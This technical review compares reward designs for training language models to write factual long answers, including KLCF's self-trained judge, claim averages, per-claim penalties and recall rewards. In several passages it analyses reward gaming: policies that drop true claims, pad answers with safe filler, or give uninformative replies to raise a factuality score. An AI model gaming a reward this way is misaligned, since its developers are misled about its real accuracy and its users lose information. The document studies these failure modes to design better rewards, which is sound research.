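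The authors chose outside labels because, they argue, a base model's knowledge may be incomplete or wrong, and using its boundary as a stand-in for truth could reinforce the model's mistakes. They describe the remaining problem as a tradeoff between honesty, meaning that the model states what it has learned, and correctness. Their reason is good, but outside labels make the judge partly a compressed record of earlier Wikipedia checks. The policy later trains on the same questions that supplied the claims. When it repeats something the base model said during preparation, the judge may already have trained on that claim and its label. If the claim was refuted, the judge would have trained on it nine times, because the data contains three copies of each refuted claim and training makes three passes through the data.

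The discarded claims are a larger problem. The judge's prompt defines "False" to include any claim that "contains errors or goes beyond your knowledge". But every negative example is a claim that Wikipedia contradicts, so the judge isn't trained to recognize claims beyond its knowledge. The 114,808 unsettled claims make up 17% of the 14B model's output, and 32% on LongWiki-Gen. They probably include many invented details about obscure people, since nobody has written down the facts that would refute them. During reinforcement learning, the judge still has to score these kinds of claims, and its accuracy on them is unknown.

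A confidence judge may not benefit much from starting with the policy's own weights. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which of their own and each other's exam answers were right. Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, which the researchers attribute to its greater knowledge of the subjects. When the models were shown only the questions, Llama predicted whether it would answer correctly with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted whether Llama would with 78.2% accuracy.

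In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three models' internal activity to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on the model itself generally did no better than probes on another model, but this overall comparison hid an advantage on factual questions. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so another model's chance of success was a good stand-in for the model's own. On the rest, the model's own activity was consistently more informative, by about 5%. There was no such advantage in mathematics.

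Those disputed questions depend most on what a particular model has learned, so a judge built from the policy's own base model may have a small advantage near the knowledge boundary. But the probes were given only the question and predicted overall success on it, so their results are not evidence that the advantage extends to telling one claim about Kalai from another. For identifying false claims in general, a more knowledgeable judge would probably be better, though it would require more computation.

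### Labelling the model's own short answers

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024), Zhang, Peng and colleagues from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent had already trained a P(True) judge for use on long answers. They found that their untuned models were overconfident and corrected this with what they call self-knowledge tuning.

The training data came from 49,862 questions based on Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The model answered each question 30 times, which gave 2,470,860 answers. Every question came with a correct answer, so no search was necessary. A separate language model compared each of the model's answers with the correct one and labelled it correct if the two implied each other, which left no answer unsettled.

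Training raises the probability of the right verdict relative to the wrong one. For a correct answer, the loss is

loss = −log [P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))]

and for an incorrect answer the two probabilities change places in the numerator. The loss is small when the judge is confidently right and grows without limit as it becomes confidently wrong.

The labels come from outside the model, as in KLCF, but the researchers kept duplicate answers, so the mix of true and false labels on each question reflects the model's own uncertainty. If the model gives Yo-Yo Ma's correct birth year, 1955, in 21 of 30 attempts and 1953 in the other nine, the training set contains 21 true examples and nine false ones. A judge that cannot tell which year is correct does best by scoring both at 0.7, the model's success rate on the question, while one that can tell will do better by scoring 1955 near 1 and 1953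 near 0. KLCF's eight samples could have a similar effect if the repeated claims remain in its training data, though tripling the false ones would change the proportions.

Tuning improved discrimination for Llama-2-7B on all five multiple-choice tests, but from a low base on some:

| Test | AUROC, untuned | AUROC, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.72 | 0.76 |
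| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| MedQA (medical licensing) | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The tuned judge is still only somewhat better than chance on medicine and misconceptions. Training on correct labels evidently does little to help it detect a misconception if the model's weights contain no sign that the misconception is false.

To train the policy, Zhang and colleagues averaged the judge's scores over the claims in each biography and used the ranking for DPO, the same kind of preference training as in FactTune-MC. These are the results per biography:

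| Model | Training | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | None | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| | Untuned judge | 6.2 | 13.2 |
| | Tuned judge | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| | Untuned judge | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| | Tuned judge | 12.1 | 14.4 |

With the tuned judge, Llama-1 produced fewer false facts and slightly more correct ones. The untuned judge cut both by about a fifth, as shortening the biographies at random would. For Llama-2, the tuned judge increased correct facts by 37% and false facts by 14%, so the biographies contained more fabrications even though the share of correct facts rose from 41% to 46%. The exact figures are uncertain because the training set had only 50 people and the test set 100.

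### How much labelled data a judge needs

Two million labels may be unnecessary if a few examples in the prompt give the judge most of its accuracy. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this, though on a different task. They asked a small base model, Qwen3-4B, to write an answer and predict the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give it for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

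Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE) alternates between two kinds of training. A reinforcement learning phase rewards good answers and accurate predictions of the scores GPT-5.4 will give them. A second phase takes the same answers, replaces the predicted scores with the actual ones, and trains the model only on those score tokens, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its own answers. The examples in this second phase cover low, middling and high scores as evenly as possible, because a model trained mostly on middling scores would learn to always predict a middling score.

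The researchers measure agreement as (1 − *e*/9)², where *e* is the average error in points. On held-out prompts, agreement rose from 0.63 for the base model to 0.73 after SEE, which correspond to typical errors of about 1.9 and 1.3 points. SEE used 160 different prompts, while reinforcement learning alone used about 5,000 and reached 0.68. Agreement also improved when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring.

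The base model's 0.63 is less impressive than it looks, because a model can score well by always predicting a typical grade. More importantly, GPT-5.4's grade for a whole answer doesn't measure whether each claim in it is true. A model can learn from 160 examples that a vague answer will get a 5 for helpfulness, but a small set of examples can't teach it all the facts it hasn't learned, such as when Kalai was born. The result, from two small models with one training run each, supports using fewer labels to teach the judge its task and its scale, but provides little evidence about how many labels would correct its factual errors.

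### What the judge does with unfamiliar claims

A judge has to score even claims about which its weights hold almost no information. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that these scores depend on how the unfamiliar examples in the training data were labeled. When a model can't infer an unfamiliar example's label from its content, it can still reduce its training error by predicting the label that such examples usually have. It then makes the same prediction for unfamiliar material after training.

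One experiment compared two judges trained on different sets of question-and-answer pairs. In both sets, half of the answers to familiar questions were correct. The answers to unfamiliar questions were all correct in one set and all wrong in the other. As new questions became less familiar, the scores from the judge trained on the first set approached 1 and the other judge's scores approached 0, whether or not the answers were right.

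Kang and colleagues argue that scoring too high is the more harmful error in a reward. If the judge gives an invented detail a high score, training makes the policy invent more, whereas a score that is too low only discourages the policy from including a detail. They therefore use a *conservative* reward model, trained on labelled answers from the same pretrained model that becomes the judge. Where that model lacks knowledge, its answers are mostly wrong, so the unfamiliar examples mostly have low labels. Answers from a more knowledgeable model don't follow this pattern, because they include correct details that the judge cannot recognize.

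They compared the two approaches with Llama-2-7B. A standard judge learned from answers by GPT-3.5 and a conservative one from answers by Llama-2-7B itself, both to the same prompts. FActScore supplied the labels, with +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. These are the shares of true facts after training the policy:

| Task | Imitation only | Standard judge | Conservative judge |
|---|---|---|---|
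| Biographies | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Film and book plots | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

The two reinforcement-trained models generated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative judge generated far fewer false ones. When prompted for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet programme, the imitation-only model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The output of the model trained with the conservative judge described the programme only as a series of short films featuring puppets, which is wrong about the short films but includes no invented plot.

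KLCF follows the main part of this recipe, since its judge learns from its own base model's claims, but it discards claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts. FActScore counts unsupported claims as false, so Kang and colleagues' judge was trained on many low labels for obscure material, while KLCF's judge is trained on obscure claims only if Wikipedia settles them.

Rebalancing may partly compensate for this. If Li and colleagues dropped true claims evenly across the three question sets, false claims would make up about 23% of the 14B judge's examples from ELI5 and 61% of those from LongWiki-Gen. A judge that cannot assess a claim like those in LongWiki-Gen would then tend to give it a low score, which discourages invented details about obscure people but also penalizes true ones. Kang and colleagues' reward limits the damage by adding two points for every true fact, so a policy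 that leaves out true facts loses reward, but an average over claims lacks this protection.

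## Computing the reward over flagged claims

A trained judge gives a score for every claim, but GRPO needs one number for the whole answer. Li and colleagues propose two ways to compute it, and both are averages. If an answer contains *n* claims with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the main version is

all-claims reward = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The variant averages only the flagged claims, those that match nothing on the question's checklist:

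flagged-claims reward = sum of the flagged claims' scores / number of flagged claims

The argument for the variant is that the checklist facts have already been confirmed against Wikipedia. The judge gets about one claim in six wrong on a balanced test, so having it score those facts again can only add noise.

Suppose the policy writes six claims about Adam Kalai, two of which match the checklist. The scores here are invented:

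| Claim | True? | On the checklist? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a computer scientist | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |
| Co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| Worked at OpenAI in 2025 | Yes | No | 0.90 |
| Does research on machine learning | Yes | No | 0.80 |
| Finished the doctorate in 2002 | No | No | 0.50 |
| Was born on 3 July | No | No | 0.20 |

The all-claims reward is 4.25/6, or 0.71, and the flagged-claims reward is 2.4/4, or 0.60. If the policy leaves out the birthday, the rewards rise to 0.81 and 0.73. The flagged-claims reward rises more because each flagged claim makes up a quarter of that average but only a sixth of the all-claims average.

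### Matching claims against the checklist

KLCF also gives the policy a recall reward for covering the checklist, which requires a model that compares answers with lists of facts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this. Given a question, an answer and a list of facts, the model labels each fact Consistent, Contradictory or Missing. To flag claims, they join the checklist items into a mock answer, which replaces the real one, and enter the policy's claims as the facts to check. They then flag the claims that the model labels Missing.

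"Missing" therefore means something quite different in the two rewards:

| Use | Reply | List of facts | Meaning of "Missing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall reward | The policy's answer | The checklist | The answer omits a verified fact |
| Flagging | The checklist, as a mock answer | The policy's claims | The checklist does not cover the claim |

Many Missing labels in the recall reward mean that the policy said too little, whereas in flagging they mean that it made many claims that the checklist can't confirm.

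A flag is only weak evidence that a claim is false. For the 14B model, Wikipedia supported an average of 38 claims per question, but the average checklist has only 11 items because a language model removes duplicates and keeps only the claims essential to the question. The claim about OpenAI could therefore be flagged even though Wikipedia supported it during preparation. Comparing answers with all the supported claims would flag fewer true ones, but the mock answer would be longer.

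The matching also makes mistakes. On two small test sets, the fine-tuned model was right in 73 of 81 English cases and 129 of 147 Chinese ones. If it fails to match a verified claim to the checklist, the judge scores that claim, as it would under the all-claims reward. The opposite mistake is worse, because the judge never scores a fabrication that the model wrongly matches to the checklist. For example, the model might match a claim that Kalai received his doctorate in 2002, an invented year, to a checklist item saying only that he has a doctorate. If only the Missing claims enter the average, the judge also doesn't score claims that contradict the checklist, so the checklist rewards have to penalize them.

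### Why the bar rises as the answer improves

Let *m* be the average score of an answer with *n* claims, and suppose the policy adds a claim with score *s*. The average changes by

(*n* × *m* + *s*) / (*n* + 1) − *m* = (*s* − *m*) / (*n* + 1)

This is positive only if the new claim's score *s* is greater than the current average *m*, so whether adding a claim raises the reward depends on the other claims in the answer.

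In the example, the claim about machine learning scores 0.80, which is above both averages for the six-claim answer. Once the policy has dropped the two false claims, the averages are 0.89 and 0.85, and the same true claim now lowers them. Dropping it too raises them to 0.92 and 0.90. Under the all-claims reward, the policy can keep gaining by dropping claims until only "Kalai is a computer scientist" is left, with a reward of 0.95. The answer with the highest reward is therefore a single very safe claim. This problem arises whenever some true claims score lower than others, even if the judge ranks every true claim above every false one, as it does here.

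In Li and colleagues' training curves for the 14B model with the full KLCF reward, the average truthfulness reward rose from about 0.85 to about 0.95. A claim scored 0.90 would therefore have raised a typical answer's truthfulness reward at the start of training and lowered it by the end. Answers still grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, because the recall reward favored covering more facts.

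Even with the trained judge as the only factual reward, the policy's answers stayed far longer than one claim. Its LongWiki recall of 0.37 corresponds to at least 12 supported claims per answer, down from at least 21 before training. On LongFact, the lower bound was about 40 supported claims both before and after training. One reason is that a model that usually writes 30 claims will seldom write only one, so GRPO rarely has such an answer to reinforce. The scores on LongFact may also have been more uniform, which would have left less to gain from dropping the weaker claims.

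Averaging also makes the incentive to remove any one fabrication weakest in long answers, which have the most room for them. If an answer's claims average 0.9 and one of them scores 0.2, deleting that claim raises the average by 0.7/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of claims. The gain is 0.175 for a five-claim answer but only 0.018 for a 40-claim answer, which other differences between the sampled answers can easily outweigh. Leaving the checklist claims out of the average reduces this effect somewhat.

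A policy can also raise an average by padding its answer with safe statements. If the Kalai biography kept both false claims and added five safe statements scored 0.98, its all-claims reward would be 0.83, higher than the 0.81 it gets for removing the birthday. The flagged-claims reward would rise to 0.81, provided the new statements weren't on the checklist. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of padding from early experiments at Meta, where the reward measured detail as well as precision. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model wrote that he is an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then added many correct facts about immigration law.

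### A fixed price per claim

The bar stops moving if the reward is a sum, with a fixed price *c* for each claim:

sum reward = (*s*₁ − *c*) + (*s*₂ − *c*) + … + (*s*ₙ − *c*)

A claim now adds to the reward if it scores above *c*, whatever the other claims are. With *c* = 0.6, the highest-reward version of the Kalai biography keeps all four true claims and drops both false ones.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward of this form. They replace the judge's score with the result of a web search, 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't, and subtract 0.6. A correct claim earns 0.4 and an incorrect one loses 0.6, so the policy gains on average by stating any claim that has more than a 60% chance of being correct. Kang and colleagues' reward of +2 for a true fact and −3 for a false one is the same rule multiplied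 by five. The rule is also a claim-by-claim version of the penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests.

When *c* is 0, a false claim carries no penalty, so the policy loses nothing by adding guesses. When *c* is 1, a true claim adds nothing to the reward and a false one subtracts a full point, so no answer can score higher than one that makes no claims. Liu and Wang tried six values of *c* from 0 to 1 and found that 0.6 gave the best combinations of accuracy and recall, while 1 made the model overly conservative.

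Their results offer only modest support for the reward itself, because it is the last of several training stages. The reward raised the share of supported claims from 82.5% to 84.4% on FactBench (a set of questions that tend to prompt fabrications), from 89.8% to 90.2% on LongFact, and from 64.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The untrained model scored 45.7% on biographies, so most of the improvement there came from the earlier stages and from a filter that removes claims the model is unsure of.

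On difficult subjects, the formula can also favor breaking the format. Liu and Wang give a malformed or off-topic answer a reward of −1, but a well-formed answer with 9 correct claims out of 20 gets 9 − 12 = −3. They first train the policy on format and relevance, which probably makes this uncommon.

The main difficulty with a judge that relies on the model's own knowledge is calibration. Adding 0.2 to every score does no harm when the scores are averaged, but it adds 0.2 per claim to a sum and so favours longer answers. The rebalanced training data also makes the scores of KLCF's judge too low for real use. If the scores were perfectly calibrated on that data, a deduction of 0.6 per claim would require a claim to have a 96% chance of being true on ELI5 and 84% on LongWiki-Gen, counting only claims that Wikipedia confirms or refutes. To make 60% the real break-even point, the deduction would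 have to be about 0.08 on ELI5 and 0.31 on LongWiki-Gen. A developer would need to recalibrate the judge for each kind of question before using the same deduction for all of them.

### Repairing the average

Chen and colleagues keep an average but change it. When they rewarded precision alone, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. Their reward for an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* are correct, is

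*F* / (*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

They add 1 to *T* to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but, as Amatya and colleagues point out, this also rewards additional claims at the same precision. With the judge's scores, the added 1 has the same effect as an extra claim scored 0. A policy that has written one claim scored 0.95 would increase its reward by adding any claim scored above 0.48. In an answer with 30 claims averaging 0.90, however, a new claim would still need to score above 0.87 to increase the reward. The added 1 thus prevents one-claim answers but makes little difference to long ones.

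This is how the different rewards score the Kalai biography as the policy removes its lowest-scoring claims:

| Claims left | All-claims average | Flagged-claims average | All-claims average with 1 added to *n* | Sum with *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Five, without the birthday | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| The four true claims | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 1.15 |
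| Three, without machine learning | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| The two on the checklist | 0.93 | Nothing flagged | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Only the profession | 0.95 | Nothing flagged | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The logarithm has more effect on long answers. Adding a true claim raises log(1 + *F*) by roughly 1/*F*, which shrinks with length at the same rate as the claim's effect on precision. In a long answer with a precision of 0.90 and λ = 0.1, a claim would be worth stating if it had more than about an 81% chance of being true, instead of 90%, whether the answer had 30 claims or 100.

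Chen and colleagues report that their full method raised precision by 23 percentage points and the number of correct facts by 23%. In a replication by Amatya and colleagues, correct facts instead fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography and from 20.0 to 18.1 on general questions, while precision rose by one to three points. The replication used a tenth of the original training, so it is weak evidence against the published result. But the configuration that Chen and colleagues released sets λ to zero, so the factual reward's only incentive to say more is the added 1, which has a tiny effect at more than 20 claims per answer.

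A cruder fix rewards the model for every claim, which encourages fabrications as much as true claims. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that learned to avoid errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. The researchers then added a reward equal to the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. The answers became longer, but this version was the least accurate of those they compared on three benchmarks, including LongFact and FActScore.

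Chen and colleagues avoided the problem differently in their DPO experiments, by pairing only answers whose lengths differed by at most 10%. A model trained on such pairs can't gain much by leaving out doubtful claims, so it has to replace them with better ones.

### When nothing is flagged

If every claim in an answer matches the checklist, the flagged-claims reward has nothing to average and needs a default value. The first version of the KLCF paper set it to 0, and the revision sets it to 1.

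With a default of 0, the two-claim biography that gives only Kalai's profession and the paper gets the lowest possible reward, even though both claims are verified. Adding the invented birthday raises the reward to 0.2, while adding the true OpenAI claim raises it to 0.9. The policy therefore learns to always state something beyond the checklist, even if it has to make it up. With a default of 1, the same biography gets the maximum reward. Adding the birthday lowers it to 0.2, and adding the OpenAI claim lowers it to 0.9. The policy then learns to stay within the checklist, because adding any other true fact lowers the reward unless the judge gives that fact a perfect score.

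GRPO can make these effects very large. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight earn the same flagged-claims reward and the eighth contains nothing flagged. If this were the only reward, the eighth answer would get the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, −2.65 with a default of 0 or +2.65 with a default of 1, even if the other seven each earned 0.95.

A default of 1 is better for reducing fabrication, since it doesn't penalize an answer for containing only verified facts. But an answer with no claims also has nothing flagged. Unless the developers treat it separately, it would also earn 1, and only the other rewards would discourage it. Developers could instead use the all-claims average whenever nothing is flagged. The two-claim biography would then earn 0.93, so adding the OpenAI claim would change its reward only slightly, while adding the birthday would still reduce it sharply.

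This case probably becomes rare as training continues, because answers with dozens of claims will almost always go beyond an 11-item checklist. It is more likely early in training, when answers are only about 100 tokens long.

### The two averages compared

Li and colleagues trained the 14B base model once with each average, keeping the rest of KLCF's reward:

| Test | Measure | Base model | All claims | Flagged claims |
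|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Share supported | 46.8% | 61.2% | 60.7% |
| LongWiki | Precision | 0.435 | 0.552 | 0.548 |
| | Recall | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.643 |
| LongFact | Precision | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.691 |
| | Recall | 0.614 | 0.776 | 0.751 |
| | Win rate | – | 94.6% | 91.0% |
| Factory | Precision | 0.302 | 0.348 | 0.350 |
| | Recall | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.284 |
| | Win rate | – | 65.5% | 56.2% |

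Factory is a set of difficult questions that people have checked. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 picks the trained model's answer over the base model's, with each pair shown in both orders.

The all-claims reward scored better on every measure in the table except precision on Factory, but mostly by small margins. The half-point difference on FActScore is negligible. The nine-point difference in win rate on Factory is about twice what chance variation among 250 questions would typically produce, though a second training run could easily change it. The flagged-claims reward mainly lowered recall, while precision was nearly the same.

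Li and colleagues attribute the difference largely to gaps in the checklist. When a true claim is missing from it, the variant treats the claim as new and relies on the judge's noisy score. They add that scoring every claim gives a broader and more stable signal.

Gaps reduce the variant's intended advantage, but they don't by themselves make it worse than the all-claims reward, because that reward relies on the judge's score for those same claims. Stability is a more convincing explanation. An average over fewer scores is noisier, and if the judge's errors were independent, the noise in the example would be about 22% greater with four claims than with six.

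The formulas suggest that recall was also lower because averaging only the flagged claims gives the policy less incentive to state verified facts. These facts tend to get high scores, so stating them raises the all-claims average. In the example, adding the two checklist claims to the four flagged ones raises that average from 0.60 to 0.71, while the flagged-claims average stays at 0.60. If the experiment used the default of 0 for answers with nothing flagged, that could also have lowered recall by rewarding answers for going beyond the checklist.

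### What the reward costs

Li and colleagues report that computing KLCF's reward takes 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for a reward that retrieves evidence. KLCF therefore saves 929 seconds per step and recovers its 20 hours of preparation after about 78 steps. Two passes through the 14B model's 13,230 training questions, at 64 questions per step, take about 413 steps. Over those steps, computing the reward takes about 35 hours for KLCF, including the preparation, and 121 hours for retrieval. The comparison is rough because the preparation and the training used different numbers of chips.

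Retrieval can be faster than these figures suggest. Chen and colleagues cut the time to check an answer by web search from two minutes to less than five seconds by running the searches and model calls in parallel, using a pool of 70-billion-parameter models. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the amount of text the models have to read. Li and colleagues measured about 1,450 input tokens per answer for KLCF's reward, about 57,000 for FActScore, and about 334,000 for VeriScore, a similar method that checks claims by web search.

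Flagging probably increases KLCF's total computation, because skipping the judge on checklist claims saves less than the matching uses. The matching model writes a short analysis of each claim before labelling it, whereas the judge's score requires only the probability of a single word.

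## Keeping the model from saying too little

When the reward is an average of the judge's scores, the policy can raise it by dropping true claims that score below the average. KLCF counters this by also rewarding the policy for stating the facts on the question's checklist. How well this works depends on how much one more claim adds to the total reward.

### KLCF's combined reward

Li and colleagues compute two rewards by counting the labels that the matching model gives the checklist items:

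recall reward = Consistent / (Consistent + Contradictory + Missing)

checklist precision = Consistent / (Consistent + Contradictory)

If an answer states six of eleven items correctly, gets one wrong and omits four, its recall reward is 6/11, or 0.55, and its checklist precision is 6/7, or 0.86. An answer that mentions none of the items gets 0 for both.

The full reward is

R = κ × recall + γ × checklist precision + μ × truthfulness + 0.1 × quality + length + format

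where κ, γ and μ add up to 1. Li and colleagues settled on κ = γ = 1/4 and μ = 1/2.

The quality score comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a small model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers often keep a policy from degenerating by penalizing it for drifting from its starting point. Li and colleagues consider that penalty unsuitable when training starts from a base model, so they use the quality score instead. The length term is 0 for answers of up to 850 tokens, then falls steadily to −1 at 2,048 tokens. The format term is −1 if the policy fails to mark off its reasoning and answer as instructed, and 0 otherwise.

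While the 14B model trained, the recall reward rose from about 0.4 to 0.75, checklist precision from 0.88 to 0.98, truthfulness from 0.85 to 0.95 and quality from 0.1 to 0.8. After weighting, the increase in recall added about 0.09 to the total reward, quality 0.07, truthfulness 0.05 and checklist precision 0.03. The quality term may therefore have influenced the answers more than its weight of 0.1 suggests.

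### What one more claim is worth

Suppose an answer contains ten claims with an average score of 0.9, and the checklist has eleven items. The policy considers adding a true claim that the judge would score 0.7. If the claim is on the checklist, the recall reward changes by

1/4 × 1/11 = +0.023

Whether or not it is on the checklist, the truthfulness reward changes by

1/2 × (0.7 − 0.9) / 11 = −0.009

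A checklist fact therefore gains 0.014 overall, while any other true fact with the same score loses 0.009.

Adding a checklist fact earns the same reward for recall in an answer of any length, but a fact that scores below the answer's average lowers that average less in a longer answer. Once an answer has 19 claims averaging 0.9, adding another checklist fact raises the total reward even if the judge scores it 0. The reward does less to discourage omissions in short answers. If a biography of Kalai contains only two claims, averaging 0.925, adding a checklist fact scored 0.7 lowers the total reward by 0.015.

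The six-claim biography from the earlier example shows the limits of this protection. Suppose Kalai's checklist has eleven items and the biography covers two of them, the profession and the paper. The three factual terms add up to 0.65. Removing the birthday and the doctorate year, both false, raises the total to 0.74. Removing the true claims about machine learning and OpenAI raises it further, to 0.76. If the policy then drops the paper, the total falls to 0.75. The combined reward thus keeps both checklist facts in the biography but still favors deleting the true claims that aren't on the checklist.

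The policy isn't shown the checklist, so it can't limit its answer to the facts on it. A claim scored 0.7 is worth adding to the ten-claim answer if it has at least a 40% chance of being on the checklist. In a 40-claim answer with the same average, an 11% chance is enough. The recall reward can therefore encourage a general habit of stating relevant facts, including many that aren't on the list. Past 850 tokens, the length term discourages this habit. A ten-token claim then lowers the reward by another 0.008, though the recall gain from a checklist fact can still outweigh that.

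The two checklist rewards also discourage careless guessing. If an answer has six items right and none wrong, a correct guess at a seventh adds 0.023 to the reward through recall, and a wrong guess subtracts 0.036 through checklist precision. If we ignore the judge's score, guessing raises the expected reward only when the policy has more than a 61% chance of being right. This is close to the 60% threshold that worked best for Liu and Wang, but here the threshold falls as the number of correct items rises.

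### The effect of each weight

Li and colleagues trained the 14B base model with six sets of weights. Here they are in order of the weight on truthfulness:

| Weights (recall, checklist precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Factory recall | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.239 | – |
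| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.490 | 0.695 | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.273 | 79.3% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.692 | 0.706 | 0.781 | 0.281 | 70.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 0.296 | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.679 | 0.434 | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.241 | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 0.243 | 15.3% |

When truthfulness has no weight in the reward, the policy states more supported facts than the base model, but its precision is slightly lower. The checklist can penalize errors on the facts it lists, but not invented details about anything else.

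Precision rises almost throughout as weight moves from the checklist to truthfulness. Recall does not fall consistently, though Li and colleagues say it does. It barely changes on LongWiki until the truthfulness weight passes 1/2, and over the same range it rises on LongFact and Factory. It drops sharply only in the last two rows. Those are also the only rows with no weight on recall, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the heavier truthfulness weight or the missing recall reward caused the drop.

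The arithmetic suggests that the missing recall reward was largely responsible. With weights of 0.1 on recall and 0.8 on truthfulness, including a checklist fact scored 0.7 in a 40-claim answer would still raise the reward by 0.009 through recall and lower it by only 0.004 through average truthfulness. A small recall weight might therefore preserve most of the coverage and keep precision well above 0.552, but none of the six runs used one.

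The last row is the closest to a pure test of self-assessment. Its precision and recall imply these approximate claim counts per answer, where the supported counts for LongWiki and LongFact are again lower bounds:

| Test | Supported claims, base model | Supported claims, truthfulness reward alone | Unsupported claims, base model | Unsupported claims, truthfulness reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
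| LongWiki | 21 | 12 | 27 | 5 |
| LongFact | 39 | 41 | 18 | 11 |
| Factory | 15 | 16 | 35 | 16 |

Training on the judge's scores alone removed many unsupported claims on LongFact and Factory without reducing the number of supported ones. On LongWiki, it removed most of the unsupported claims but also nearly half of the supported ones. That loss may be partly because most of the judge's training examples from similar questions were probably false. This can't fully explain it, because Factory's questions are also difficult and the policy lost no supported claims there. The policy may also have learned to answer LongWiki's kind of question briefly, since the training questions included a set built like LongWiki but none built like Factory.

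The last row also doesn't show the effect of the judge alone, because its weights of 0 apply only to the two checklist rewards. The quality score was still part of the total and may have kept answers from shrinking further.

The checklist-only model had a much higher win rate, however. On Factory, GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to the base model's 81.5% of the time, whereas it preferred the truthfulness-only model's answers to the base model's just 15.3% of the time. Both models wrote about 16 supported claims per answer, but the checklist-only model added roughly 43 unsupported ones, compared with 16 for the truthfulness-only model. GPT-4.1 evidently preferred the fuller answers even though most of the extra content lacked support. A developer who chose the weights by win rate would choose a model that fabricates more.

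### KLCF against other training methods

Li and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model of the same size that had already learned to imitate the reasoning and answers of DeepSeek-R1. The table compares KLCF with other ways of training it:

| Training | FActScore | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact F1 | Factory F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
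| None | 48.7% | 0.532 | 0.503 | 0.760 | 0.403 | 0.507 | 0.175 |
| Intuitor | 52.7% | 0.580 | 0.505 | 0.774 | 0.397 | 0.502 | 0.183 |
| DPO, FActScore | 53.0% | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.765 | 0.407 | 0.512 | 0.190 |
| DPO, KLCF rewards | 54.9% | 0.584 | 0.505 | 0.779 | 0.432 | 0.530 | 0.186 |
| GRPO, FActScore | 57.6% | 0.647 | 0.472 | 0.780 | 0.406 | 0.504 | 0.184 |
| GRPO, FActScore and number of claims | 53.9% | 0.568 | 0.616 | 0.757 | 0.652 | 0.685 | 0.247 |
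| KLCF | 55.7% | 0.597 | 0.663 | 0.783 | 0.668 | 0.692 | 0.242 |

Intuitor rewards the model's confidence in its own output and uses no outside labels. It improved precision a little and left recall about the same.

Adding a claim count to the retrieval-based FActScore reward, to encourage the policy to say more, raised F1 on LongFact from 0.504 to 0.685, close to KLCF's 0.692. On Factory, this combined reward scored slightly higher than KLCF, at 0.247 against 0.242. With one training run per method, neither difference is large enough to rank them. KLCF's stronger advantage is that it achieved about the same results without any searches during training. It was also more precise than the combined reward on all four tests. For a developer interested only in precision, though, the FActScore reward without the claim count did better than KLCF on the FActScore and LongWiki tests.

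The same KLCF rewards raised LongFact recall from 0.403 to 0.668 with GRPO, but only to 0.432 with DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of answers. Apparently the recall reward has little effect unless the policy tries out longer answers during training.

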